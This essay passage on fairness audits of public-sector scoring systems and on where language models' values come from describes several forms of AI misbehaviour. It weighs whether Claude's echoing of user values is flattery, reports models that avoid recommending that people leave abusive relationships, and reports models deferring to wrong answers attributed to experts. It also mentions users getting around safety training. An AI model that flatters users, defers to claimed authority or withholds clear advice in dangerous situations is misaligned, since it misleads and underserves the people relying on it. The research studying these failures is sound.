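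Passi and Barocas spent six months with a company's data science team and similarly concluded that whether a project seems fair often depends as much on how the team formulated the problem as on the finished model. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides problem formulation into choosing what to predict, which inputs to use, and which people to make predictions about.

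An auditor can turn this work into five questions:

1. What does the target variable stand in for?
2. Who made the labels, and for what purpose?
3. What do the categories leave out?
4. Who bears each kind of error?
5. What does the score trigger?

Some of the answers can be tested by measuring the same thing twice. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a model based on pupils' test results. Nobody's teaching changes that much in a year, so the model was probably measuring something other than his teaching.

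Another check is to compare a score with independent evidence about what it is meant to measure. COMPAS scores would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, but only because both use arrest data.

### Medical spending in place of medical need

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients who will benefit most, assuming these are the patients with the greatest need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Tools of its kind score about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates.

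The software scored patients based on their insurance claims from the previous year and did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers had health records as well as scores, so they could compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

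The gap arises because the software's target variable was medical spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so software that predicts spending accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poor transport, demands from work and children, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

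This software predicted spending accurately. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked only whether equal scores corresponded to equal costs for both groups would have found little wrong. The industry's main evaluation had the same limitation, because the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

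The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients, using the same procedure and again excluding race, and changed only the target. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
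| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

These programmes mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, rather than reduce total spending, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care. A hospital that cared only about finding expensive patients would choose the model trained on total cost, but the model trained on avoidable cost was better than either of the others at finding savings. The model trained on illness found almost as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost, and its top-ranked group had nearly twice the share of Black patients. So even a hospital that wanted only to save money had little reason to predict total cost, except that the figures were easy to get and everyone else used them.

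The study's best-known figure, which is larger than any in the table, comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows the size of the gap, but changing what the model predicts would not close it alone, since the model trained to predict illness reached only 26.7%.

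Doctors corrected very little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and the difference could easily be chance. The manufacturer confirmed the finding in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it tried a target that combined health with cost, as the researchers suggested, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

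The hospitals' first assumption, that the sickest patients benefit most from better-coordinated care, would remain untested even if they measured need perfectly. Some of these patients may be too ill for such care to make much difference.

### A yearly average in place of fortnightly income

Australia's Robodebt scheme was automated but did not use AI, and the same questions apply to it. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry, the Department of Human Services designed it to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11. A minister proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. By November 2019 the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

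The amount a person could claim depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but Robodebt spread their income for the whole year evenly over 26 fortnights. It then calculated a debt from the difference between this average and the income the person had reported while on benefits, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight in the first half of the year, or $26,000 in total, then loses the job and earns nothing. They claim benefits only in the second half and truthfully report no income. Averaged over the whole year, their income is $1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden $13,000 over the 13 fortnights they claimed benefits.

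The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. If a simplified benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, an income of $1,000 would reduce it to $50. The scheme would therefore calculate an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights and demand $5,850 from a person who owes nothing.

Suppose someone else has the same job for the same six months, but claims benefits while working and falsely reports an income of zero. At $2,000 a fortnight, this person is entitled to nothing and owes the full $6,500. Robodebt would again demand $5,850. It had the same two facts about both people, a yearly income of $26,000 and 13 reports of zero income, so no adjustment to the formula could have distinguished the honest person from the dishonest one. Officials needed evidence of when each person had earned the money.

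The category "annual income" leaves out changes in earnings during the year, and this omission harms some people far more than others. Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

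Jacobs and Wallach, citing a Human Rights Watch report, describe a related fault in Britain's Universal Credit. The system counted income over a month starting on the date of the person's claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. The developers could have found the fault by moving the start date and checking whether the calculated income changed.

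A category can also leave out certain ways of living. Denmark pays some benefits at a higher rate to single people. An article from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes an algorithm called Really Single that predicts whether claimants have a partner. One of its parameters covers "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns, so someone had to decide which households are normal.

The government lost money if Robodebt missed a real overpayment, but the loss from a false one fell on somebody who had recently needed welfare. Australian prime minister Albanese's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the inquiry's finding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

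We can tell from the arithmetic that averaging will charge honest people, but not whether anyone wanted this. The budget history is better evidence of the government's priority. The timing is also better evidence, because an institution's priorities are clearer when it keeps an error after a warning than when nobody has noticed the error, and the scheme ran for roughly two more years after Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017.

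### Dutch citizenship: yes or no

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a model that scored applications for childcare benefit. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs the model from government documents and a report by the Dutch data protection authority. The model gave points for several dozen risk factors. One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores.

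The government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty International seems right to answer that an input that affects the score is a risk factor, even if it treats all foreign nationalities alike. The tax authorities might have had a better defence if only citizens could claim the benefit, but any parent who lived legally in the country and worked or studied could qualify. Officials who doubted a foreign parent's right to live there could have checked it directly.

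The model learned from applications that officials had previously classified as correct or incorrect, and an incorrect application was not necessarily fraudulent. Officials described the model as a check for inaccuracy, but they could label the parents it selected as fraudsters for even small mistakes. A missing signature could be enough for the authorities to reclaim everything they had paid.

When the model selected a family, the family's payments stopped immediately, before anybody had established a mistake. The civil servant who reviewed the case did not know why the score was high, and parents who asked what was wrong often got no answer.

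Another rule applied to parents whom officials had already labelled as fraudsters and who had to repay more than €3,000. Officials automatically added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence, and the parents could no longer repay in instalments. The threshold was the same for everybody, but it was much harder on the poor because the government covered up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income families and 33.3% for high-income ones. Suppose two families at these rates each spend €5,000 on childcare, both forget a signature, and officials label both as fraudsters and reclaim the whole benefit. The poorer family owes €4,800 and can't repay in instalments, while the richer family owes €1,665 and still can.

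The documents also explain some of these choices. Officials used the €3,000 limit to process thousands of payment plan requests more quickly. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of their new detection methods, which gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not the accusations were right. Speed and recovered money were not inputs to the model, but both affected what happened to families with high scores.

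In this scandal, the authorities were up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks, according to a Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysis of all applications from 2014 and 2018, reported in NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). This finding doesn't show whether the authorities were wrong about these parents more often. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with incomes under €20,000. We can't judge how skewed this is without knowing how many applicants had incomes that low, but the authorities did admit that lower incomes made a high score more likely.

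Staff also used nationality without the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the data protection authority separately objected that the tax authorities still held records of over 1.4 million people's dual nationality in 2018, four years after they should have deleted them. The data protection authority later fined the tax authorities €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

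The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International doesn't claim that the model caused all the harm. Removing the citizenship input would have ended one form of discrimination, but not the suspended payments, the unexplained accusations or the €3,000 rule.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam designed Smart Check with this scandal in mind. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a five-year effort that cost hundreds of thousands of euros. The city hired consultants, spoke to academics, chose a model that people can interpret, and asked welfare recipients for their views. It also gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw unusual access.

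The existing process had flaws. Until 2007 the welfare department visited every applicant at home. More than half of later investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, gave to MIT Technology Review (republished by the Pulitzer Center). The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found a real problem.

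The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Human experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides its bias against non-Dutch applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few institutions do. Their errors went the opposite way from the model's, as they were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, an auditor could have found that the model was biased, but not whether it was worse than what it would replace.

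Engineers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to everyone else. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved it. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and "investigation worthy" in the training data.

On the test data, reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But Lighthouse Reports found that other gaps grew. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and reweighting made this worse. The difference in how often a flag was wrong for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also increased, as expected when fairness measures conflict.

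In the summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model on real applications. The pilot went badly:

- The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.
- It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the first version.
- The number of investigations rose, when the aim had been to reduce it.
- Investigations were about as likely to find a problem as they had been under the caseworkers.

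A threshold that was too low could explain the extra investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Because the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, the city could not compare how often the model and the caseworkers wrongly flagged people from different groups over the same months. The audit also had limits because privacy law meant that the city ran the journalists' tests itself, and the city could not reproduce all of its earlier results.

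The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, and it abandoned the whole project in autumn 2024. Its entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, is marked "out of use" but still describes the model as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate, which contradicts the pilot's result.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had promised to see whether the model worked rather than insist that it must, and by that standard the city kept its word. Hans de Zwart thought from the start that the project had "fundamental [and] unfixable problems". The Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, thought so too. It persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the project affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate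 when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree.

Outside experts disagree too. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that checks government systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and without characteristics such as gender. Amnesty International wants the public sector to keep AI out of such decisions altogether. In a 2026 interview in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts said it was difficult to decide whether to stop using algorithms for fraud detection. She said that completely preventing discrimination in them is almost impossible, and suggested that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

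### Unequal error, wrong proxy or disputed purpose?

Critics often call these systems biased, which can mean that a system makes more mistakes about one group than another, that it predicts the wrong quantity, or that it serves an aim that some people reject.

A thought experiment helps to tell these complaints apart. A complaint is about unequal error if it would disappear once the system predicted its target perfectly. It is about a wrong proxy if it would disappear only once the system perfectly measured what the institution says it cares about. If it would remain even then, it is about the purpose, and no gain in accuracy will resolve it.

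The hospital software wrongly used spending as a proxy for illness, so even a perfect prediction of spending would have ranked Black patients below equally ill white ones. Equalising the errors in predicted cost between the two groups would have achieved nothing, because they were already roughly equal. Robodebt's false debts also came from a wrong measure, and using correct fortnightly incomes would have prevented them, though people could still object to pursuing welfare recipients over small debts from years earlier. In the Dutch scandal, families would still have been ruined over a missing signature even if the system had detected incorrect applications perfectly.

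Smart Check drew all three complaints. Its errors were unequal across groups in both the first test and the pilot. Its labels were a doubtful proxy, since a model that perfectly matched caseworkers' judgements would have copied their mistakes. Part of the Participation Council's objection was also about error, because a perfect model would not have flagged any honest applicant for investigation. But even a perfect model would not resolve the objection to scoring everyone who asks for help, or de Zwart's question about why the city wasn't looking for people who never claim benefits.

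Whether critics can say a system uses the wrong proxy or must dispute its purpose depends on the institution's stated goal. Cost is a bad measure of patients' need, but if the hospital software's stated goal had been to find expensive patients, its target would have been correct, and critics would have had to attack the goal. An institution can therefore avoid the charge of using a wrong proxy by admitting to a less attractive purpose. Jacobs and Wallach want open debate about such purposes, because affected people find it harder to take part once experts have turned the debate into mathematics.

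### What this means for Pitt's claim

Pitt asked what makes one number in a design a value and another just a measurement. Obermeyer and colleagues offer a practical test, in which auditors change the number, keep everything else the same, and see who moves up or down in the ranking. Another team with the same data should get the same result, whatever its politics. Auditors can therefore identify a value empirically, if that means finding the standard a system uses to rank people.

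But to show that a ranking by cost reflects a priority, an auditor has to look beyond the software to how the ranking is used, such as when a hospital assigns nurses by it. Tests of the software also don't reveal motives. The hospital experiment can't show whether the company wanted to save money or used the most convenient figures. For Robodebt and the Dutch model, the evidence of motive came from budgets, policy documents and officials' reactions to warnings. This fits Johnson and Verdicchio's view that values belong to the whole arrangement, not just the software.

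Some technical details suggest a purpose. Amsterdam weighted otherwise identical training cases differently by nationality. The city most likely wanted to spread wrongful investigations more evenly, though an engineer who thought caseworkers had been unfair to foreigners might have used the same weights just to correct the labels.

Pitt can still reply that any values auditors find belong to the people who made these choices. That is plausible for Robodebt, since the government openly wanted the money, but less convincing for the hospital software. As far as anyone knows, nobody endorsed putting healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones, and the manufacturer helped look for a fix once it knew. If a value has to be somebody's endorsement, as Pitt says, that ordering expressed no value, even though it affected who got a nurse.

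## Where the values of language models come from

Researchers found out what the hospital software favoured by changing its target from medical spending to illness and seeing which patients moved up the list. A language model has no single target they can swap in this way. If a chatbot praises a government, or answers as if the user lives in the United States, the cause could be the text it learned from, the company that trained it or the way the user phrased the question. Different people would have to fix each of these, so it helps to know which one is the cause.

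### Why questionnaires mislead

Researchers first looked for models' values by giving them tests written for people. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) lists personality inventories, moral surveys and measures of national culture as examples. The Political Compass Test was also popular. It asks how far people agree with a series of statements, then places them on a chart with one axis from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian.

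In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that the Political Compass Test is a poor guide to a language model's politics. Most earlier researchers had made models pick one of the test's multiple-choice answers. When Röttger's team let models reply freely, they gave substantially different answers. The answers also changed when the team reworded a statement or the instruction that forced a choice. For example, a model might normally respond to a statement about taxes by setting out the arguments on each side. If it has to choose "agree" or "disagree", the researcher records an opinion that an ordinary user would never have seen.

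It is also unclear what a score means. Psychologists can check whether people who score high on extraversion behave more sociably, but a test that predicts how people behave may not predict how a model does. Huang and colleagues doubt that we can learn anything useful about a model from its score for extraversion or hedonism.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, examine the assumptions in models' responses rather than asking models for their opinions. Another approach is to give models tasks that involve trade-offs and see how they handle them. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave six models 30 everyday tasks, such as choosing a flight or working out a restaurant bill with a tip, and ran each task 100 times. A hundred American crowdworkers did the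 same tasks.

Three-quarters of the people paid 11% more for a fruit basket from a farmers' market than for one from a chain store, while most of the models rarely did. When dividing pupils into study groups, people and GPT-4o often spread high achievers across the groups, but the other five models grouped pupils by ability. All six models differed significantly from the people on 21 of the 30 jobs, and the models differed from one another on 27. The main tests date from 2024, so newer models may choose differently. Some of the differences may also reflect knowledge rather than values. For example, GPT-3.5 regularly tipped less than 10%, but it might have been wrong about American custom.

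Some researchers still use surveys, but repeat them far more often. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Each model's answers varied with the wording, but around a stable centre. Of 21 models that the researchers describe in detail, 11 gave a narrower range of answers than the people of any country in the survey. Most of the leading commercial models were closest to people who prize excitement, power and independence, a group that makes up only about a tenth of the survey's respondents. Repetition deals with the problem of unstable answers, but it doesn't show that a model's advice would reflect the values in its survey answers.

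### From state media to chatbots

The best evidence that a model picks up leanings from its training text comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature. Its six studies tested whether governments that control their media also influence chatbots. In Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026), Hannah Waight objects to the common idea that AI learns from the internet neutrally, arguing that institutions have already shaped the material available to learn from.

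The researchers began with CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They searched its Chinese-language documents for five-word sequences that matched material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese documents and roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. State material can therefore make up much of what a model learns about a government even if it is a small part of the whole collection. It also spreads through apps, reposts and ordinary web pages, so a developer who blocked only the websites of state newspapers would probably miss much of it.

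Companies rarely disclose what data they used to train their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested the models for memorisation. They gave each model the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media and checked whether it supplied the rest. Models did so 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. This suggests that the companies had trained them on the material or on copies of it. But a model can memorise a phrase without becoming more favourable to the people who wrote it.

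To test for influence, the researchers further trained Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated media. They asked the original and retrained models about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer of the two nearly 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

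Of the six studies, only this one tests the causal effect of training text, because the researchers changed the training themselves and compared the results. But it used an older, fairly small model and a concentrated dose of state media. Commercial models learn from such material mixed with much other text, and then go through post-training. So the experiment shows that state media can shift a model, but not how far it has shifted any particular product.

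Two of the studies therefore examined commercial models, asking the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine human raters judged the answer in Chinese more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The researchers found the same pattern with questions from real users, and with questions about Russia and North Korea asked in those countries' languages. The pattern was stronger in larger models. These audits show that changing the language changes the answer, but they can't establish why. State media in the training data would produce this result, but developers might also have post-trained the models differently in each language.

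The last study covered 37 countries in which one language is dominant. If a country had little press freedom, models were more favourable to its government in its own language than in English. Where the press was free, language made little difference, though models were in some cases slightly less favourable in the country's own language. Waight and colleagues say that this result is correlational. Countries with less press freedom may differ in other ways that affect online writing, such as how many people can afford to go online.

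The team audited the commercial models in 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of its members, later repeated the main tests on newer models and found the same pattern. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every newer model gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English.

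Messing also tested memorisation with 2,000 phrases, half from state media and half from general Chinese web text. The newer models completed far more of the phrases than the older ones, including more of those from general web text, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that state media now has more influence.

State media text appears in an open training collection, and commercial models can recite some of it. Training an open model on more of this text made its answers more favourable to the government, and commercial models also tend to favour the government. No single study traces state media text through to a commercial chatbot's answers, but it probably contributes to this tendency.

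The finding also makes it harder to say whose values a model has. Chinese officials wanted favourable news coverage, while an American company may have wanted only a model that could write good Chinese. Van de Poel's account requires designers to have intended a value, so it implies that such a model does not embody favour towards the Chinese government. The government's priority still affected the product, because the government had supplied some of the data. Waight and colleagues warn that states now have another reason to control their media, since this may shape chatbots' answers.

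### Which country's rules?

The language of a question also affects what a model assumes about the person asking. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without identifying a country. They gave each prompt to four models from American developers and three from Chinese developers, in both English and Chinese, under three different instructions. A bilingual annotator then recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers relied on, without knowing which model had written it.

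When the researchers told the models to give only one answer, 74.5% of the English prompts got American rules and 53.3% of the Chinese prompts got Chinese rules. That instruction is a forced choice, however, much like the ones that made political questionnaires misleading. The results for all seven models under each instruction show how much it mattered:

| Instruction to the model | English prompts answered with US rules | Chinese prompts answered with Chinese rules |
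|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 51% |
| Be helpful, direct and concise | 25% | 45% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Models assumed Chinese rules for about half of the Chinese prompts, whether or not they had to give a single answer. For English prompts, they usually compared several countries or explained general principles, but they assumed American rules much more often when they had to give a single answer. A company that tells its chatbot to give one definite answer could therefore cause it to assume American rules for English prompts, which the underlying model mostly avoids.

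The developer's nationality explains little of this. When told to give one answer to an English prompt, the Chinese models used American rules 81.1% of the time and Chinese rules 0.6% of the time. The American models used American rules 69.6% of the time. The developer did seem to affect how readily a model chose one country's rules. Across all three instructions, Gemini-3-Flash used American rules for 53.9% of English prompts, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4.

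Wang and Suresh suggest that training text is one likely cause. Americans write a disproportionate share of the English text on the web, so a phrase like "income tax" often appears near the name of an American agency. The audit can't separate the effect of training text from the effects of post-training, translation or hidden instructions from the company. Its prompts were also very short, and real users might mention a city or currency that reveals where they live. The labels seem fairly reliable, since a second annotator who checked 150 answers agreed on 83.3% of them.

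An assumption about where a user lives reflects a judgement about which users are normal, even though it may sound purely factual, and people who don't fit it are served less well. Someone in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese could receive a fluent account of China's rules and never learn about a German benefit. Immigrants and international students are especially exposed, because they may not know enough about local rules to notice the mistake. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask which country the user means, or begin by stating which country its answer covers. They recognise that too many questions would be tiresome, particularly for newcomers who don't know the official terms.

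### Moral judgements in nine languages

These results might suggest that a model acquires a whole moral outlook with each language. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) tested one version of this idea. People who live with corrupt officials may come to see a bribe as a reasonable way to get something they are owed. If their writing reflects this view, a model might judge bribery less harshly in their language.

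Powdthavee had six models rate the acceptability of various actions in nine languages, from Danish, whose speakers live with very little corruption, to Bengali, whose speakers live with much more. Some questions concerned institutions, such as making an informal payment to an official to obtain a permit, and others concerned private life, such as deceiving a friend. The first study collected 48,128 ratings and found no effect of institutions. The ratings did not differ significantly more between languages on the institutional questions than on the private ones, and the differences between languages did not reliably follow differences in corruption, the rule of law and press freedom.

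The second study added scenarios that had the same institutional problem in the background but didn't name it, and its results were mixed. Languages differed more on these scenarios than on private dilemmas. But the main planned comparison, with scenarios that named the problem, was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086). The link between moral and institutional differences was not significant either, with a correlation of only 0.16. The correlation rose to 0.52 when Powdthavee left out Chinese, but he made that decision after seeing the data and treats the result as something to test again. The differences were also small. The largest standard deviation among the scenarios with an unnamed problem was 0.34 on a five-point scale.

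Powdthavee's explanation is that post-training gives models a uniform response to openly described corruption, which hides differences they learned from each language. This is possible, but the study didn't test it, since it compared prompts and never changed a model's training. The models may also have learned few such differences in the first place. State media repeatedly praise the same leaders and institutions, while remarks that excuse a bribe are probably scattered and contradicted by others. A model could therefore learn how Chinese newspapers describe the Communist Party without learning a distinctively Chinese view of right and wrong.

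### What developers add

Comparing a model before and after post-training is the clearest way to isolate the developer's influence, because both versions learned from the same original text. Zhang and colleagues compared several open models this way and found that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, shifted every model's survey answers. It moved the answers of Alibaba's Qwen almost directly towards the human average, but moved those of earlier versions of Meta's Llama in a noticeably different direction. These results are good evidence that developers' choices change a model's answers, though a questionnaire may be a poor guide to what the model values.

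A government can also influence a model through its developer. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Companies follow such rules knowingly, whereas state media can influence a foreign company's model without the company's knowledge.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek illustrates how hard it is to tell these influences apart. Messing compared nine recent models and found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. Its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Powdthavee found that, in Mandarin, an earlier DeepSeek model was stricter than Western models about institutional scenarios but not about private dilemmas. Company restrictions on political content could explain both findings. But DeepSeek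 also trains on a lot of Chinese text, and Waight's experiment showed that such text can affect answers in other languages. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its choice of training data as well as the languages it supports and its moderation policies.

Some developers write down the values they want their models to have. Anthropic trains its Claude models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and has written a constitution that explains how Claude should behave. To see which values appeared in practice, Huang and colleagues at Anthropic took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rather than people read the conversations and label the values.

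The labels covered 3,307 values, from "filial piety" to "architectural clarity". "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%. Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%, most strongly when users wanted help with something harmful. A few rare labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", may have come from conversations in which users had got around the safety training.

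This broadly matches what Anthropic wanted, but it is weak evidence that the written principles caused the result, because the study did not include a version of Claude trained without them. The labelling models had also learned to value helpfulness, so they may have applied that label readily. Human reviewers thought that 98.8% of the labels they checked were accurate, which makes gross errors unlikely. But the models could still have favoured "helpfulness", because it fits almost any answer that does what the user asked.

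A model trained to hold a value may also act on it only in some situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training (post-training to make a model behave as its developer intends) often generalises poorly. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings of models, has found that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

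Earlier experiments at the company suggest that the training method affects how well a model's values carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reports that training older Claude models on examples like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, although the model faced no such dilemmas itself. Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Explaining why an action is better seems to carry over to new cases more easily than showing the right action. In van de Poel's terms, a constitution records the values a developer intended, and only tests in unfamiliar situations can show whether the model embodies them.

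Developers may also give a model a style of advice that favours some choices over others. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four models' replies with the top-voted human replies to 11,565 posts on a Reddit relationships forum. In one post, a man complained that he would have to pay most of the cost of a house because his girlfriend earned less. The top reply called him selfish, while a model thanked him for sharing his feelings and gave him a numbered list of things to consider.

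Van Nuenen then looked at 153 posts for which at least 70% of the human replies used language about leaving the relationship. Many of these posts concerned abuse or threats to someone's safety. The models often recognised the same danger as the people and used terms like "red flags" about as often, but recommended leaving only about half as often. The gap grew as the human replies became more unanimous, so uncertainty about whether a situation was harmful doesn't seem to explain it.

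Safety training could make models reluctant to tell people what to do, but van Nuenen didn't test the cause, and models might also be averaging the many kinds of advice in their training text. Reddit isn't the right standard, because its voting system rewards blunt replies and its users hear only one side of each story. Still, a model that responds to someone describing abuse with a list of things to reflect on isn't neutral, because that person may take the list as a reason to stay.

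### What users bring

Defenders of the neutral-tool view argue that users supply the purposes, and the Claude conversations partly support this. Claude often expressed the same value as the user, for instance by emphasizing authenticity when the user asked for it. This happened in 20.1% of the conversations in which Claude supported values the user had expressed, but in only 1.2% of those in which it strongly resisted them. The values Claude expressed also varied with the subject, with "healthy boundaries" especially common in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

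It is harder to say whether this is good service or flattery. A chatbot that helps someone plan a wedding should probably adopt that person's idea of a good wedding, but one that adopts a user's theory about why a colleague is plotting against them could do harm. The study did not record whether Claude or the user mentioned a value first, although Huang and colleagues assume that users influenced Claude more than Claude influenced them.

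In a more controlled test, Zhang and colleagues described different situations to the models before asking survey questions, varying the economic conditions, social norms, risks and hierarchies. Answers about power, excitement and pleasure changed easily, while answers about concern for other people changed very little. Asking a model to reason before it answered made it 10–14% less responsive to most of these descriptions, but 13% more responsive to those that emphasised risk. So users can change some of the values a model expresses much more easily than others.

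Users also influence a model's answers in ways they don't intend. People who write in Chinese because they find it easier may get answers that assume Chinese law or describe the Chinese government more favorably, because training linked the language to those answers. These users asked for neither, so it would be misleading to say that they chose the goals the answers serve.

### Deference to experts

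A model may also give a claim too much weight because of who supposedly made it. This bias is separate from a moral or political leaning, since a model could be even-handed between political parties and still agree with anyone who claims to be a doctor. It is easier to measure than a leaning because researchers can test it with questions that have known answers, so they don't need to agree on what a fair answer would be.

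Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a note that somebody endorses a particular wrong answer. They vary only how expert that person is. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 medical questions right on its own, 74 when a student endorses the wrong answers and 60 when a senior doctor does. Of the 20 answers lost with the doctor, six are due to a suggestion from someone with little authority and 14 to the doctor's higher status.

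Researchers have run this kind of test on 11 models, using mathematical, legal and medical questions and endorsers with four levels of expertise. Wrong endorsements misled the models more when they came from people with more expertise. They also made the models more confident in their wrong answers. The researchers found signs of the bias in the models' internal workings, and adjusting those workings could improve a model's answers even when an expert endorsed a wrong one.

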